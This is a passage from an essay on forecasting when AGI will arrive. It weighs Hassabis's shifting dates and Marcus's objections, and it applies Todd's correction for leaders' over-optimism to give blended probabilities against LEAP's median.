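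Hassabis's two ranges meet at 2031, and a forecaster who learns something new ought to revise his date. Marcus doesn't rule out that Hassabis learned something between the two forecasts. But the midpoint of the range moved by three and a half years in a few months, and Hassabis gave no reason for the change in the remarks Marcus quotes.

Marcus's other objection is about what AGI means, on which he agrees with Hassabis. In January Hassabis defined it as a system with every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new style of art or a theory as original as general relativity. He would also require human-level physical skills. Hassabis said that existing systems were nowhere near this, however many open mathematical problems they had solved, because thinking of an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. Marcus concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade.

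In reply, a defender of early dates can point to Marcus's own record. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the recent progress in mathematics, and Todd notes that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus was badly wrong about this milestone, but he could still be right about AGI if inventing a theory requires abilities that solving problems does not. By the same reasoning, an optimist's good record on milestones may not carry over to AGI either.

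### Correcting Hassabis's date

Correcting Hassabis's date of 2030 shows how much depends on this carry-over. He gave the date in mid-2026, so he expected a wait of about four years. By Todd's rule, the true wait would be four to twelve years, ending between mid-2030 and mid-2038. The rule doesn't include probabilities, so suppose a listener gives a 10% chance that the wait is no longer than Hassabis said, 50% that it is at most twice as long and 90% that it is at most three times as long.

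If the rule does not carry over from milestones to AGI, she needs an estimate that doesn't use his date. She could take LEAP's median of 2050 and assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, which gives 11% by mid-2030, 21% by mid-2034 and 29% by mid-2038. If she isn't sure whether the rule carries over, she can average the two sets of figures, weighted by her confidence that it does.

| Confidence that the rule carries over | AGI by mid-2030 | By mid-2034 | By mid-2038 |
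|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| 25% | 11% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Her median date is mid-2034 if she is certain that the rule carries over, late 2036 if she gives it an even chance, and 2050 if she rejects it. Her estimate for Hassabis's own date barely changes, because 2030 is at the early end of the corrected forecast's range. LEAP's definition is less demanding than his, so estimates based on it are probably too high for the kind of AGI he described.

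The rule deserves some weight because the leaders' six-month forecasts and their AGI dates draw on much the same knowledge of what their companies are building, and METR's report suggests that research at one of those companies really has accelerated. But Todd derived the rule from short waits, in which a leader often has to predict only the next step of a visible trend. Over four years, errors in projecting the trend add up, and AGI may require a discovery that can't be predicted from trends. Naam's data suggest that even abilities that AI shows on tests transfer slowly to real work. Todd also measured the leaders as a group, and Hassabis may be more cautious than most, in which case tripling his wait would overcorrect.

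The leaders' longer forecasts would be better evidence, but few have come due. Todd and the AI Futures Project have graded their own predictions publicly, which long-range forecasters have rarely done, but Musk and Amodei do not seem to have published anything similar. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI comes due in early 2027, Musk's latest date is the end of that year, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. A miss in early 2027 would be strong evidence against Anthropic's date but almost none against the corrected version, which extends the deadline to about the end of 2030.
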